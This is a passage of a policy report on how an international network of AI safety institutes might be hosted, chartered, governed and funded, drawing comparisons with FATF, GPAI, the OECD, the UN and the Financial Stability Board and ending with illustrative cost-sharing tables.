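The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has had its secretariat at the OECD for more than thirty years without becoming part of the OECD. It sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and assesses how well countries follow them. Like the Network, it is not based on a treaty (*Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020*). It began as a temporary body, and its ministers made its mandate open-ended only from 2020.

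Under FATF's *Mandate* (2019), a Plenary of all members decides by consensus, adopts the work programme and budget, and appoints a President from among the members. The President oversees the secretariat and owes a duty "entirely to the FATF and to no other authorities or institutions".

According to an OECD vacancy notice, FATF's Executive Secretary, who heads the staff, is responsible to FATF's Plenary for carrying out the work programme and accountable to the OECD for managing staff and money. FATF therefore decides which countries to assess and what standards to apply, while the OECD's rules cover matters like contracts, discipline and spending. These responsibilities could conflict, for example if the Plenary wanted to hire somebody faster than the OECD's rules allowed.

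The notice lists about 70 staff, based in Paris and at a training institute in South Korea. AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year* reports 71, including people on loan from other employers. Salaries took up about €9.35 million of the budget.

FATF combines this permanent office with a rotating presidency. It used to change its President every year, with the Vice-President taking over. In 2019 the ministers extended both terms to two years, mainly to give the leadership more visibility. They also staggered the appointments, so that the Vice-President is halfway through a term when a new President takes office.

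The staff also provide continuity. According to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *FATF (The Financial Action Task Force)*, Violaine Clerc of France became Executive Secretary in June 2022. She still held the post in July 2024, when the presidency passed from T. Raja Kumar of Singapore to Elisa de Anda Madrazo of Mexico. A similar change at the Network would currently move most of the work from one government to another.

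FATF and GPAI each had their own members, chair and founding text, and both had their staff at the OECD, so the host alone cannot explain why FATF stayed separate while GPAI merged with the OECD. FATF's members must pay fees, while GPAI relied on voluntary contributions. FATF is the recognised authority in its field, but GPAI had to compete with the OECD. FATF's staff also do much of its substantive work, including research and country evaluations. GPAI's staff had to leave such work to others, and an office that only handles administration is much easier to merge with another.

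The Network would resemble FATF in its legal form but have less influence. FATF has the backing of finance ministers, and its network of regional bodies assesses more than 200 countries and territories. A host would treat an office of two people very differently from one of 70. It might place the two in an existing team, under a manager who also had OECD work to finish. The members could guard against this by stating in the hosting agreement that only they could set the staff's tasks, and by having a say in choosing the head of the office.

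FATF is also a weaker precedent for handling secrets than IAPS hoped when it took FATF as a model for a clearing house. The national units that investigate suspicious payments have their own organisation, the Egmont Group, with which FATF cooperates, and FATF's mandate does not include running a secure channel between them. FATF's staff handle politically sensitive matters, and its Plenary can meet in closed session, but this is different from storing a method for making an AI model reveal dangerous knowledge.

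### Members outside the OECD

Seven of the Network's ten members are OECD countries, and the EU takes part in the OECD's work under a special protocol. Singapore and Kenya do not belong to the OECD, so some people suspect that an OECD-hosted office would treat them as guests.

Singapore's experience suggests that the problem is manageable, because a body can use the OECD's offices and still choose its own members and leaders. Singapore has belonged to GPAI from the start and co-chaired a GPAI meeting in New Delhi in February 2026. FATF's member list includes Singapore, China and India, and a Singaporean official led FATF for two years.

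An international organisation may normally hire only citizens of its member countries. FATF, however, opens its senior vacancies to citizens of any OECD or FATF member. GPAI was arranging something similar in 2024, when it promised all members "equal footing". The Network could ask for the same rule, so that a Kenyan tester could apply.

GPAI members outside the OECD, such as Singapore, are not on a fully equal footing. GPAI's members approve their own budget, but it forms part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD countries adopt. Singapore can therefore vote on the programme but has no vote in the organisation that employs the staff. This would matter less under a separate agreement like FATF's, in which the members fund the office themselves.

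Kenya's position is more difficult because it belongs to neither GPAI nor FATF. If the Network made its own agreement with the OECD, it could list Kenya as one of its members. If the Network became part of GPAI, Kenya would have to apply for membership. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists conditions that include adherence to the OECD's recommendation on AI, an active record in promoting responsible AI, the ability to nominate experts and annual dues of €20,000. All 47 existing members would also have to agree. Kenya might well succeed, as Senegal is already a member, but it could reasonably resent having to apply to join governments it already works with.

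Joining GPAI would also change who directed the work. Most of its members have no institute in the Network, yet all would have an equal say in the programme. GPAI's 2022 terms excluded work on national defence, while the institutes test models for cyberattack skills and other abilities with obvious military uses. The British and American institutes seem unlikely to bring their more sensitive findings to such a large meeting.

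The OECD does not appear to have made a public offer to host the Network. *Safer together*, which appeared on its website, presented the OECD as one of several options. Cormann came closest to the subject in February 2026, when a moderator asked him about an international centre for responding to AI incidents. He replied that GPAI's common framework for reporting incidents could develop into one over time. It would coordinate alerts between governments and AI developers, and companies would not face penalties for reporting in good faith.

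Such a centre would overlap with the Network's early plans, since the 2024 Seoul statement also mentioned monitoring harms and incidents. It would not replace the Network's work on testing. Cormann's answer suggests the OECD wants to expand its own AI work, which could make it a willing host but also more likely to compete with the Network.

### The United Nations

The UN would give the secretariat the widest legitimacy and a staff of international civil servants, but it is a poor fit for a group of ten that tests advanced AI. Almost every government belongs to the UN, and many would reasonably expect a say in an office it hosted. These include governments from which the American and British institutes want to keep their methods secret. NIST described American participation in the Network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence, so the United States is unlikely to accept a UN host.

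Neither The Future Society nor Brookings pushes strongly for the UN to host the Network. The Future Society's *Safer together* recommends that the Network work with the UN selectively, in ways that protect its independence and technical focus. Brookings advises the UN to bring existing groups together rather than build a new AI body. The institutes could do much of this without being hosted by the UN, for example by contributing evidence to its scientific panel on AI.

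### How the models compare

The ratings below are for a small office that coordinates work and keeps records, while the institutes do the testing. Technical hiring matters less for such an office than for a laboratory, though someone who maintains test logs needs to understand them. The British institute probably has an advantage here, because it already employs engineers and the Centre for Future Generations describes it as a "startup within government". The OECD can offer attractive terms, including salaries free of French income tax, but when it advertised for someone to head FATF's staff, it asked for a degree in a subject such as law or economics.

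| Model | Continuity | Neutrality | Speed | Technical hiring | Handling of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member country | High while the host stays committed | Low, unless an independent chair controls the content | High | Good in a strong institute | Good systems, but members must trust one government |
| Office rotates with the chair | Low | Fair over a full cycle, but each host can favour its own agenda | High within a term, with delays at handovers | Depends on the host | Poor, because files move between governments |
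| IAPS mixture | Fairly high, if the core institutes stay stable | Mixed, because two members have permanent places | High, if somebody is clearly in charge | Good, through secondment | Fair, but files may sit in several countries |
| OECD host with a separate mandate, like FATF | High | Fairly high | Medium | Fair, though it must follow OECD staff rules | Untested for AI methods; access could stay with the ten members |
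| Part of GPAI at the OECD | High for the office, but the Network could lose its identity | Fairly high, though OECD countries control the overall budget | Medium to low, with consensus among 47 members | Fair, with more emphasis on policy | Poor for sensitive tests, because too many governments take part |
| United Nations | High | Highest in formal terms | Low | Probably difficult | Poor for this group |

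## What would a founding charter have to settle?

A charter would have to settle who instructs the secretariat's staff and how the ten members agree on those instructions, regardless of who hosts the secretariat. The two founding texts of 2024 cover neither question, so the members would have to write most of the charter from scratch.

Drafters could borrow a good deal from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to prevent financial crises. Its members come from 24 jurisdictions and the EU, including every member of the Network except Kenya. Governments created the board in April 2009, and it had a charter by September. The *Financial Stability Board Charter* (2009) has seventeen articles and is seven pages long without its annexes.

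### Purpose and limits

Before the first meeting, CSIS wanted the members to publish a statement of their goals, functions and relations with other organisations, and perhaps a full list of the risks they would test for. The mission statement that followed a month later has no such list. It also does not mention outside evaluators (companies and research groups that test AI for others), although the members wrote their July 2026 guide for these evaluators.

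A charter's limits would probably cause more argument than its aims. IAPS did not see the Network as a standard-setting body and wanted it to stay out of the question of how much risk from AI is acceptable, because that is a value judgement. The Future Society, in *Safer together*, suggested that members might recognise each other's evaluations, so that a model tested by one institute would count as tested everywhere in the Network. This would save developers time and money, but a test result would work almost like a certificate, and each member would have to trust the weakest institute. Mutual recognition seems premature, given that two institutes published different pass rates for the same agent after one exercise. A charter could exclude it for now and let the members add it later.

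The FSB's list of tasks ends with a catch-all, "any other tasks agreed by its Members". Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an expansion of the list.

### Core members, associates and observers

The Network has no published criteria for joining. CSIS suggested that newcomers first show a minimum of expertise and capacity, while IAPS proposed three tiers.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
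|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in all activities, lead groups, help run the Network, for example by hosting meetings |
| Associate member | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, use some resources, follow decisions without a vote | Contribute to groups, share relevant information |
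| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies, civil society groups | Join particular groups or projects, use selected resources | Give expert advice, support public engagement |

IAPS expected core members to have strong cybersecurity, since they would see everything the Network shares.

Applied strictly, the scheme might have made Kenya and Australia associates at the San Francisco meeting, although the hosts had invited them as equals. In October 2024, according to CSIS, neither country had said clearly whether it would set up an institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists India with Canada and France among the countries that formed an institute by joining up existing institutions. India therefore seems to meet the test for core membership, yet it is not in the Network.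 A charter with tiers would need a clause that protects the founders, a procedure for applicants like India, and a rule, which IAPS does not discuss, for moving a member down a tier.

*Safer together* suggests that groups of countries could share a regional institute, with the EU as the model. This would spare small countries the cost of their own, but regional seats could overlap with national ones. France already has its own seat and a share in the EU's. Singapore could end up in the same position through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and Kenya through the African Union.

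### Chinese institutions

China had no national institute when IAPS wrote its proposals, so IAPS said members could admit either the Chinese government as an associate or particular Chinese researchers and organisations as observers. Britain had done something similar at the Bletchley Park summit, where it invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the institutes. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition that includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. It exists mainly to represent China abroad and does not test models itself, though several of its members do. Its leaders credibly claim to have the government's support, but the exact relationship is unclear. The status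 of its predecessor, an earlier Chinese AI safety network, was even less clear, since *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) found relatively little government involvement in it.

The association's loose structure should not disqualify it, because Canada's and France's institutes are coalitions too. It does not qualify for the core tier because it has no clear public mandate and does no testing of its own. Associate membership fits better. IAPS also intended that tier for countries that do serious work but whose presence makes existing members uneasy. As an associate, the association could join working groups and observe decisions, but not vote on them.

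Observer status would commit the members to less than full membership would. The Shanghai AI Lab has built a widely used evaluation platform and a benchmark that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. As an observer, for example, it could join a project on public benchmarks and leave when the project ended, without seeing any other institute's private methods.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that the Network's narrow technical mandate might allow Chinese experts to take part even if some members would not accept China in policy discussions. But the technical work is also the sensitive part, because a method for drawing out a model's full hacking skills is useful to attackers as well as evaluators.

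The Financial Stability Board (FSB) shows that rivals can work together in a non-binding body. Its members include China's finance ministry and central bank, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve. Both countries have strong reasons to cooperate, since a banking crisis in one can quickly reach the other. Their work on the board also doesn't require them to share hacking techniques, as joint testing of AI models might.

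The United States aims to counter authoritarian influence, and it would probably decide who is admitted, because under a consensus rule it could block even an observer. A charter could avoid a confrontation over admission by letting each project group choose its own outside experts, provided those experts received nothing from other groups.

China may also need the Network less than it did. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that WAICO's council may grant observer status to any non-member state. The Network's members could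 therefore be deciding whether to become observers at WAICO before they agree on whether to admit China as an observer.

### AI companies

IAPS would admit AI companies only as observers, and only to groups that need their expertise, such as those working on standard evaluation methods or model documentation. It would exclude them from any group that set the Network's priorities. The members could also invite companies to only some meetings, or take their views mainly through formal consultations. To qualify, a company would have to keep the voluntary safety commitments that developers made at the White House and in Seoul.

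Companies already take part without any published conditions. Industry representatives attended the meetings in San Diego and Seoul, and UK AISI wrote that the open questions the Network published in February 2026 came from discussions between members and the AI industry. A charter would therefore mainly restrict the role companies already have.

The test for admitting companies as observers looks weak now that Anthropic has turned away Britain's institute. The Seoul commitments, as IAPS describes them, included publishing a safety framework. A company could publish one, withhold its models from every institute and remain an observer. The members could make early access a condition, but a large developer can talk to governments directly and might decline to be an observer.

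Private organisations can also take part through a national member. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Australia's technical contributors to the third joint exercise included the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and a university institute. Rules for observers would not apply to these contributors, so a better safeguard would be to ask everyone who works on an exercise to declare their recent clients and funders.

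### How many members can block a decision?

CSIS described the Network's default in 2024 as consensus or opting in, meaning that members either all agree or take part only in the activities they choose. If the members wanted to vote, the threshold would matter a great deal in such a small group. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, seven of ten members would have to agree, so four could block a proposal.

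| Rule | Votes to pass, out of ten | Votes to block | Votes to pass if France and the EU share one vote | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | 1 | No objections | 1 |
| Two-thirds | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Simple majority | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Four members (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Together they could block any decision under a two-thirds rule, and no other group of members is as used to coordinating.

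The charter would also have to define the total from which a two-thirds majority is calculated. If only the members present counted, six votes would have been enough in Vancouver, where nine members attended according to the Australian list of participants.

A majority cannot make an institute run a test it voted against, so voting is more useful for things the Network does in its own name, such as electing a chair, admitting a member or publishing guidance. But guidance that the United States or Britain had opposed would have less influence on companies based in those countries.

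The FSB has kept consensus but made it easier to reach. Its Articles of Association (FSB, 2025) allow decisions by email and treat a proposal as approved if nobody objects after a proper opportunity to do so. If the Network adopted the same rule, an institute too busy to reply could no longer hold up a document.

Voting is more complicated because France has its own seat and is also one of the 27 countries that the EU represents. Under consensus this hardly matters, because one objection is enough to block a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, France and the EU would together have half the votes needed to block one. They would not always vote alike, since the AI Office answers to the European Commission, not the French government, but other members could reasonably feel that Europe had been counted twice.

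The FSB has much more overlap. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain all have authorities in it, alongside the European Central Bank and the Commission, and this works partly because the FSB does not vote. If the Network held votes, it could let either France or the EU vote on a given matter, but not both. The EU might vote on subjects that its AI Act covers, and France on national security, which the EU treaties leave to member states. However, many tests of hacking skills would fall under both, and France would give up part of a right it now has. Keeping consensus for most decisions is simpler.

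### Should those who contribute more have more say?

The CSIS paper, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, criticised the usual options. They argued that consensus builds goodwill but makes it hard to act, that a single leader may seem unfair, and that a rotating leader can be ineffective and favour its own country. In the long run they wanted each member's influence to match the money, time or expertise it contributed, so that members would have a reason to invest more. They expected this to make the American and British institutes the leaders, and they told the United States to earn the position by committing resources instead of merely insisting on it.

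This is somewhat fair, since an institute that does the work will resent taking orders from one that does not. The incentive could also motivate governments that care about prestige.

If votes were weighted by contribution, the members would have to agree on how to measure it. Budgets are the easiest measure, but they give odd results. CSIS put the British institute's budget at about $65 million a year and most of the others at around $10 million. If the nine other members each had exactly $10 million and votes followed budgets, Britain would hold 65 of 155 votes, or 42%. No proposal could reach a two-thirds majority without Britain, and Britain could pass any proposal with the support of four others. Singapore would have no more votes than a member that had never run a test. Counting work instead of money would be fairer, but members would then argue over how many votes a set of Kiswahili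 fraud tasks is worth compared with a testing platform.

Contributions also change quickly. Under the CSIS principle, influence should have moved from Washington to Singapore when the United States did not take part in the third joint exercise. But American officials could argue for keeping their share because the July guide was based on their draft.

Another objection to weighted influence is that the institutes with the least capacity would have the least say over the exercises that might build their capacity. Canada and Kenya, for example, would find it harder to ask for a bigger role.

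One of the CSIS paper's arguments for American leadership is that the Network's safety practices will mostly affect American companies, so the United States should help shape them. For the same reason, members without large AI companies may prefer that the developers' home government have less influence over the tests. Microsoft, one of the developers, supported the paper financially.

The Financial Stability Board offers a compromise. It gives larger economies more seats, but because it decides by consensus, they can bring more people into the discussion without gaining extra votes. The Network does something similar by having the institutes that do most of the work on a project lead it. A charter could formalize this practice and leave each member with one vote.

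### The chair and the staff

A charter would have to specify whether the chair that the United States first held still exists, how it relates to the British role of Network Coordinator, and when both end. At the Financial Stability Board (FSB), members appoint the Chair for three years, renewable once, and the Chair oversees the staff. The latest Chair, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey, began his term on 1 July 2025 (FSB, 2025).

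Bailey chairs the FSB while running one of its member institutions. The 2009 charter required the Chair to owe a duty only to the FSB, which is difficult for someone with another full-time job. The 2025 Articles explicitly allow the Chair to hold a post with a member, and they require undivided loyalty only from the Secretary General, who heads the staff. This division seems sensible for the Network too. An institute's director could chair the meetings, but the person who organised the drafting and kept the files would have no other employer.

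The Network would also need a deputy chair from a different member. Otherwise, if the institute holding the chair lost its director, as the American institute has, nobody would have a clear right to call a meeting.

The revised *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) gives the Secretary General a renewable five-year term. It also calls for enough staff on open-ended contracts to preserve institutional memory, although members may still lend employees. The FSB had a staff of 40 by 2025, but in an office of two, the same principle would mean that at least one person should not be on loan.

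### Confidential information and conflicts of interest

The mission statement leaves members to share test results "as appropriate". The IAPS scheme appears to go much further, giving core members access to all shared resources. But IAPS also suggests that methods for testing national-security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence. The two ideas are compatible if "shared resources" means only what members choose to release to the whole group, though some core members would then still know much more than others.

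The EU's AI Office poses a separate problem because it enforces the AI Act. A company that voluntarily lets the British institute test a model could find that the results have reached a regulator that can fine it. IAPS warned that companies might share less if they expected their information to be passed on more widely. The charter could limit the use of shared results to research, but a regulator might not be able to ignore evidence that a company had broken the law, so institutes would probably keep such results to themselves.

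CSIS noted that institutes may face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. A non-binding charter could not override those limits or a contract with a developer. But it could require the owner's consent before anyone passes information on, and specify what happens to that information when a member leaves.

The Network's texts don't address conflicts of interest, and IAPS discusses them mostly in connection with companies and private funding. Rules for individuals are fairly easy to write. Staff could declare their investments and wait a year before joining a developer whose models they had tested.

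Governments have conflicts of interest too. If an exercise found serious faults in an American company's model, the United States would have an interest in how the report described them, and it could block publication if decisions required consensus. Excluding it from every decision about an American model would shut it out of much of the Network's work. The charter could instead let a developer's home government attach a dissenting note but not block the report.

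The FSB's Articles also let members stand aside from any activity that does not fit their own law or policy, so that the others can go ahead. With a similar clause in the Network's charter, an absence such as that of the United States from the third exercise would be a declared choice.

### Changing the charter, reviewing it and leaving

The Financial Stability Board's members rewrote their charter within three years, so a founding text does not have to be permanent. They keep the list of members in an annex, which they have updated several times without changing the articles. The Network could list its working groups in an annex too, and require consensus only to change its purpose or its decision rules. Under such a charter, members who wanted the December 2025 change of purpose would have had to propose new wording and defend it to the others.

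Reviewing the charter every three years would suit a field that changes so fast. An expiry date is riskier because, if renewal required consensus, one dissatisfied member could end the arrangement by refusing to sign, or demand major concessions in return for signing. A safer clause would require a review but keep the charter in force unless the members decided otherwise.

A member can already leave the Network by no longer attending, and the FSB's Articles similarly allow withdrawal at any time. A withdrawal clause would be useful for dealing with the work a member leaves behind. It could require a departing institute to give six months' notice, hand over the test logs it held for others, and return or delete confidential files.

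Removing a member is harder. The FSB (2025) mentions in a footnote to its annual financial report that the Russian authorities "have agreed not to participate in FSB meetings at present". Russia is still listed as a member. The board was fortunate to get that agreement, because under consensus a member can presumably veto its own suspension. The Network's charter could let the other nine members make that one decision without the member concerned.

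### Four legal forms

The same clauses could appear in documents of very different legal weight.

| Form | Example | What members owe | Who employs the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political statement | The Seoul statement of 2024 | Nothing beyond stated intentions | Member governments |
| Non-binding charter | The FSB in 2009 | Specific duties, backed by publicity and not by courts | A host |
| Association under national law | The FSB since 2013 | Compliance with internal rules under the host country's law | The association or a host |
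| Treaty | The Shanghai agreement of 2026 | Obligations under international law | The new organisation |

The Financial Stability Board's 2009 charter makes demands on its members without binding them legally. Article 16 reads in full: "This Charter is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." Members still commit to applying international financial standards and to letting other members review them, and the board reports on how they do. A government that falls behind risks public embarrassment rather than legal action. The Network's current texts demand much less. A similar charter could commit each institute to joining one exercise every two years, or to explaining publicly why it had not.

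The 2009 charter also gave the FSB a secretariat, based in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. The FSB therefore had staff for more than three years before it became a separate legal entity.

In 2011 G20 leaders asked for a more permanent arrangement for the Financial Stability Board (FSB), and a working group compared the options. The FSB (2012) recommended an association under Swiss law and reported that a treaty organisation was not appropriate "at this juncture". It wanted to stay flexible and under its members' control, and to build up its institutions gradually. It planned to review part of the arrangement after about five years.

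The members of the Financial Stability Board adopted its Articles of Association on 28 January 2013, and the board was still a Swiss association twelve years later. The association has a budget, an external auditor and limited liability, so members do not have to pay its debts. Its Chair and Secretary General can commit it legally only with the members' approval. Members accepted a legal body for money and contracts but took on no legal duties in financial policy, because the board's policy work stays under the charter, which still has no legal force.

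The Network could copy the two documents, but it has no equivalent of the BIS, which houses the FSB and provides most of what it needs. The FSB also got its legal immunities by operating under the bank's agreement with Switzerland. A new association in London or Paris could be sued and would be subject to local tax and employment law unless the host government granted it exemptions. If the OECD or a member institute employed the staff, the Network could probably manage without an association, as the FSB did at first.

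A treaty would give the strongest guarantees, and it need not take very long. China's premier proposed the Shanghai organisation at a conference in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement a year later. But China was promoting that organisation and providing its headquarters, and countries often still have to ratify a treaty after signing it. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The Network changed its name and emphasis thirteen months after its launch in San Francisco, so a treaty written at the launch would have been out of date before most parliaments had voted on it.

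### Can an institute commit its government?

The institutes' place within government limits what they can sign. According to CSIS, the British institute is part of a ministry and the American one belongs to NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. South Korea's is in a government-funded research institute, and Singapore's was in a university centre. Their directors cannot normally conclude treaties, because under international law officials other than presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers generally need specific authority to bind their countries. China, for example, sent its foreign minister, Wang Yi, to sign the Shanghai agreement.

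The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompany a request for the member states' ministers to approve the EU's entry into a European convention on AI and human rights. If the Commission itself needs that approval, its AI Office could not join a treaty on its own.

A non-binding charter gives institutes more freedom. A director can promise what the institute controls, such as staff time, testing software and comments on a draft by a certain date, but not next year's budget or another agency's secrets. Nor can the director stop a minister from giving the institute a different job. The mission statement already allows for these limits, since the institutes agreed to act only "in line with our mandates".

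An association falls somewhere in between. The Financial Stability Board is an association under Swiss law, and its members include the US Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the European Commission, so public bodies can evidently join one. But these bodies have substantial legal powers of their own. An institute that is only a unit of a ministry would probably have to join through the ministry.

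The Financial Stability Board's members wrote their charter themselves and had the G20 leaders endorse it. The Network's institutes could likewise negotiate the working rules and then have their ministers endorse them. Ministers would have to accept the purpose and likely cost in public, which would make it a little more awkward for them to cut their institute's funding a year later, though a new government could still do so.

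## Who would pay, and how much?

The Network has no shared budget. Its ten members fund it from their own government budgets, and nobody has published a total. Each institute pays for its own staff, computing and travel, and the government that convenes a meeting pays for it. IAPS described this arrangement in 2024, when the British institute was doing much of the supporting work across projects and the US Departments of State and Commerce were backing the San Francisco meeting. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) described a similar arrangement in July 2026, with members hosting workshops and directors' meetings.

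This arrangement works as long as a wealthy funder is willing to pay. The members differ widely in what they can afford, and the gap has grown since the network launched.

### What the institutes have to spend

The table's British budget comes from the AI Security Institute's website, and the American one from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The Japanese figures are from *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the country's institute. The plan also compares staff numbers in London and Washington. Australia's budget is listed among spending measures in the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. The older figures for Canada, the EU and Singapore are from the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, which describes French funding as unclear and gives no figures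 for South Korea or Kenya.

| Member | Latest public budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year, before an increase announced in October 2026 | More than 200, at least 100 of them technical |
| United States | $11.0 million in fiscal 2026; $28.0 million requested for 2027 | About 30 (2024) |
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion in one supplementary budget | 31, some of whom also hold other jobs |
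| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year | Still recruiting |
| Canada | C$50 million for 2024–2029 | No figure |
| European Union | €46.5 million to set up the whole AI Office | About 50 expected in the safety unit (2024) |
| Singapore | S$50 million set-up grant (2022) | No figure |

CSIS supplied the estimate for the EU's safety unit. In 2024, CSIS expected the institutes to have similar numbers of staff, although Britain already had by far the largest budget. Britain's lead has since grown. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised Britain's institute another £120 million in October, but did not say over how many years. If the money covered three years, it would add £40 million a year.

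The American centre has hardly grown. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British figure. It also gives the centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

More money may be coming. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately. The $28 million request may not be met in full either. CSIS recorded a request in 2024 for an extra $47.7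 million for the American institute and related AI work, but two years later the institute was still at around $10 million.

Japan's institute is small but expanding fast. The prime minister has called for about 200 people, like Britain's institute, and the Cabinet Office plans for 60 within about a year and 100 within three years. AAP's *AI on a budget aussie watchdog trails global peers* quoted Australia's responsible minister as saying the country's institute was only beginning its work. Neither institute is likely to have many experienced people to spare for a common office soon.

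### What a small office would cost

The office would be cheap by comparison. FATF's €12.9 million budget, divided by its 71 staff, comes to about €180,000 per person for salaries and everything else. At that rate, two people would cost about €360,000 a year and five about €910,000. The full cost per person is probably higher, since some of the 71 are on loan and their home employers may still be paying them. A small office would also have far fewer people than FATF over whom to spread the cost of accounting and computer systems.

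The Antarctic Treaty Secretariat in Buenos Aires is closer in size. It has fewer than a dozen staff, who help prepare the treaty members' annual meeting and keep their records. For years, the members have contributed a total of about $1.4 million annually, part of which pays for translation. The same money would employ fewer people in London or Paris, where salaries are higher.

A Network office of three to five people would probably cost between $1 million and $1.5 million a year, including travel and a secure archive. A clearing house for confidential files would cost more, but how much more depends on security rules that the members have not written.

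### Five sources of money

The quickest source of money is the host's own budget, because using it requires no formula for dividing the cost and no transfers between governments. An office costing $1 million would take a little over 1% of the British institute's annual budget, but about 9% of the American centre's.

The drawback is that the office's funding would be only as secure as its host's. Japan's ¥8.8 billion came in a one-off supplementary budget, and a committee of the governing party has asked for steady operating grants to follow it. The British institute has long-term funding commitments, while the American centre depends on Congress for money every year. A host that pays for everything can also redirect the staff. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the American centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, and a secretariat on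 the same payroll could have received the same request.

Smaller institutes would find it even harder to second staff to the Network than to contribute money. Japan's Cabinet Office has asked other ministries to lend its AI safety institute about 13 officials for one or two years each, and only one of them would handle relations with foreign institutes. If Japan lent that person to the Network, it would need someone else for its own liaison work.

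Turnover would also be high, since an office of four secondees on two-year terms would replace two of them in an average year. Secondment suits a single project, such as a joint exercise, better than it suits keeping the archive.

IAPS thought contributions could be voluntary at first, coming from the institutes or other parts of government. Governments can start giving immediately, without a treaty or charter. They can also choose what they pay for, and they tend to prefer funding research that carries their name over paying staff such as an archivist. The pledges in San Francisco, for example, all went to research on AI-generated content. An office that depends on voluntary contributions may also struggle to keep its staff, as GPAI's did.

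Under a system of **assessed contributions**, each member owes a sum fixed by a formula. IAPS suggested this for a more established Network and mentioned GDP as one possible basis. The income is predictable enough to offer staff permanent contracts, and no member can attach conditions to its share. But a member can still threaten not to pay, and the threat is more serious if its share is large.

A ministry would have to commit to such payments, which would also protect the institutes' budgets. If the institutes had to pay, a small one in a rich country could owe a large part of its budget under a formula based on national wealth.

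**Companies and foundations.** IAPS was open to private money, especially for specific projects, if the Network adopted stronger transparency rules. The sums available are large. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give up to £200 million in credits for using their models to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, alongside £100 million from the government.

The laboratory is separate from the British institute and will use AI to detect biological threats. But the Network tests the companies' products, so it would be much harder for it to accept such a gift. Credits are an awkward case because testers need them to run a company's models. A reasonable rule would let a company provide access for a test of its own model, under terms that every participant could read, but bar it from paying anyone's salary. Foundations do not usually sell AI models, but they have their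 own priorities, and an office funded by a three-year grant may have to close when the grant ends.

### Dividing $4 million among ten members

The table shows three ways the members could divide a hypothetical budget of $4 million a year, which would cover the office and at least $2.5 million of joint work. These splits are illustrations calculated for this report, and no government has proposed them. The calculations use rounded estimates of 2025 GDP from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), published in October 2025. France pays separately, so the calculations subtract its GDP from the EU's to avoid counting it twice.

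| Member | GDP, $ trillion | Equal shares | By GDP | By GDP, 22% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.6 | $400,000 | $1,835,000 | $880,000 |
| EU without France | 17.7 | $400,000 | $1,061,000 | $880,000 |
| Japan | 4.3 | $400,000 | $258,000 | $523,000 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | $400,000 | $240,000 | $487,000 |
| France | 3.4 | $400,000 | $204,000 | $414,000 |
| Canada | 2.3 | $400,000 | $138,000 | $280,000 |
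| South Korea | 1.9 | $400,000 | $114,000 | $231,000 |
| Australia | 1.8 | $400,000 | $108,000 | $219,000 |
| Singapore | 0.57 | $400,000 | $34,000 | $69,000 |
| Kenya | 0.14 | $400,000 | $8,000 | $17,000 |

The second method splits the $4 million in proportion to each member's share of their combined GDP of $66.7 trillion. The third caps each member's share at 22%, as the UN does for its regular budget. The United States and the EU would both exceed the cap, so each pays $880,000. The other eight split the remaining $2.24 million in proportion to their GDP, and each pays roughly twice as much as under the second method.

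If members paid equal shares, the United States would provide only 10% of the budget, but Kenya would pay nearly 48 times what it would owe under a formula based on GDP alone, which is plainly unfair. Under that formula, Kenya would owe about $8,000 and the United States would provide 46% of the budget. Relying so heavily on one country would be a poor basis for a neutral office, especially if votes were proportional to payments. The American share would also equal about a sixth of the American centre's budget.

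The ceiling looks like the best of the three options. It would reduce the American share to 22%, and Kenya would pay about $17,000, less than the €20,000 GPAI charges its members. Japan and Britain would each pay about half a million dollars, a trivial sum for the British institute.

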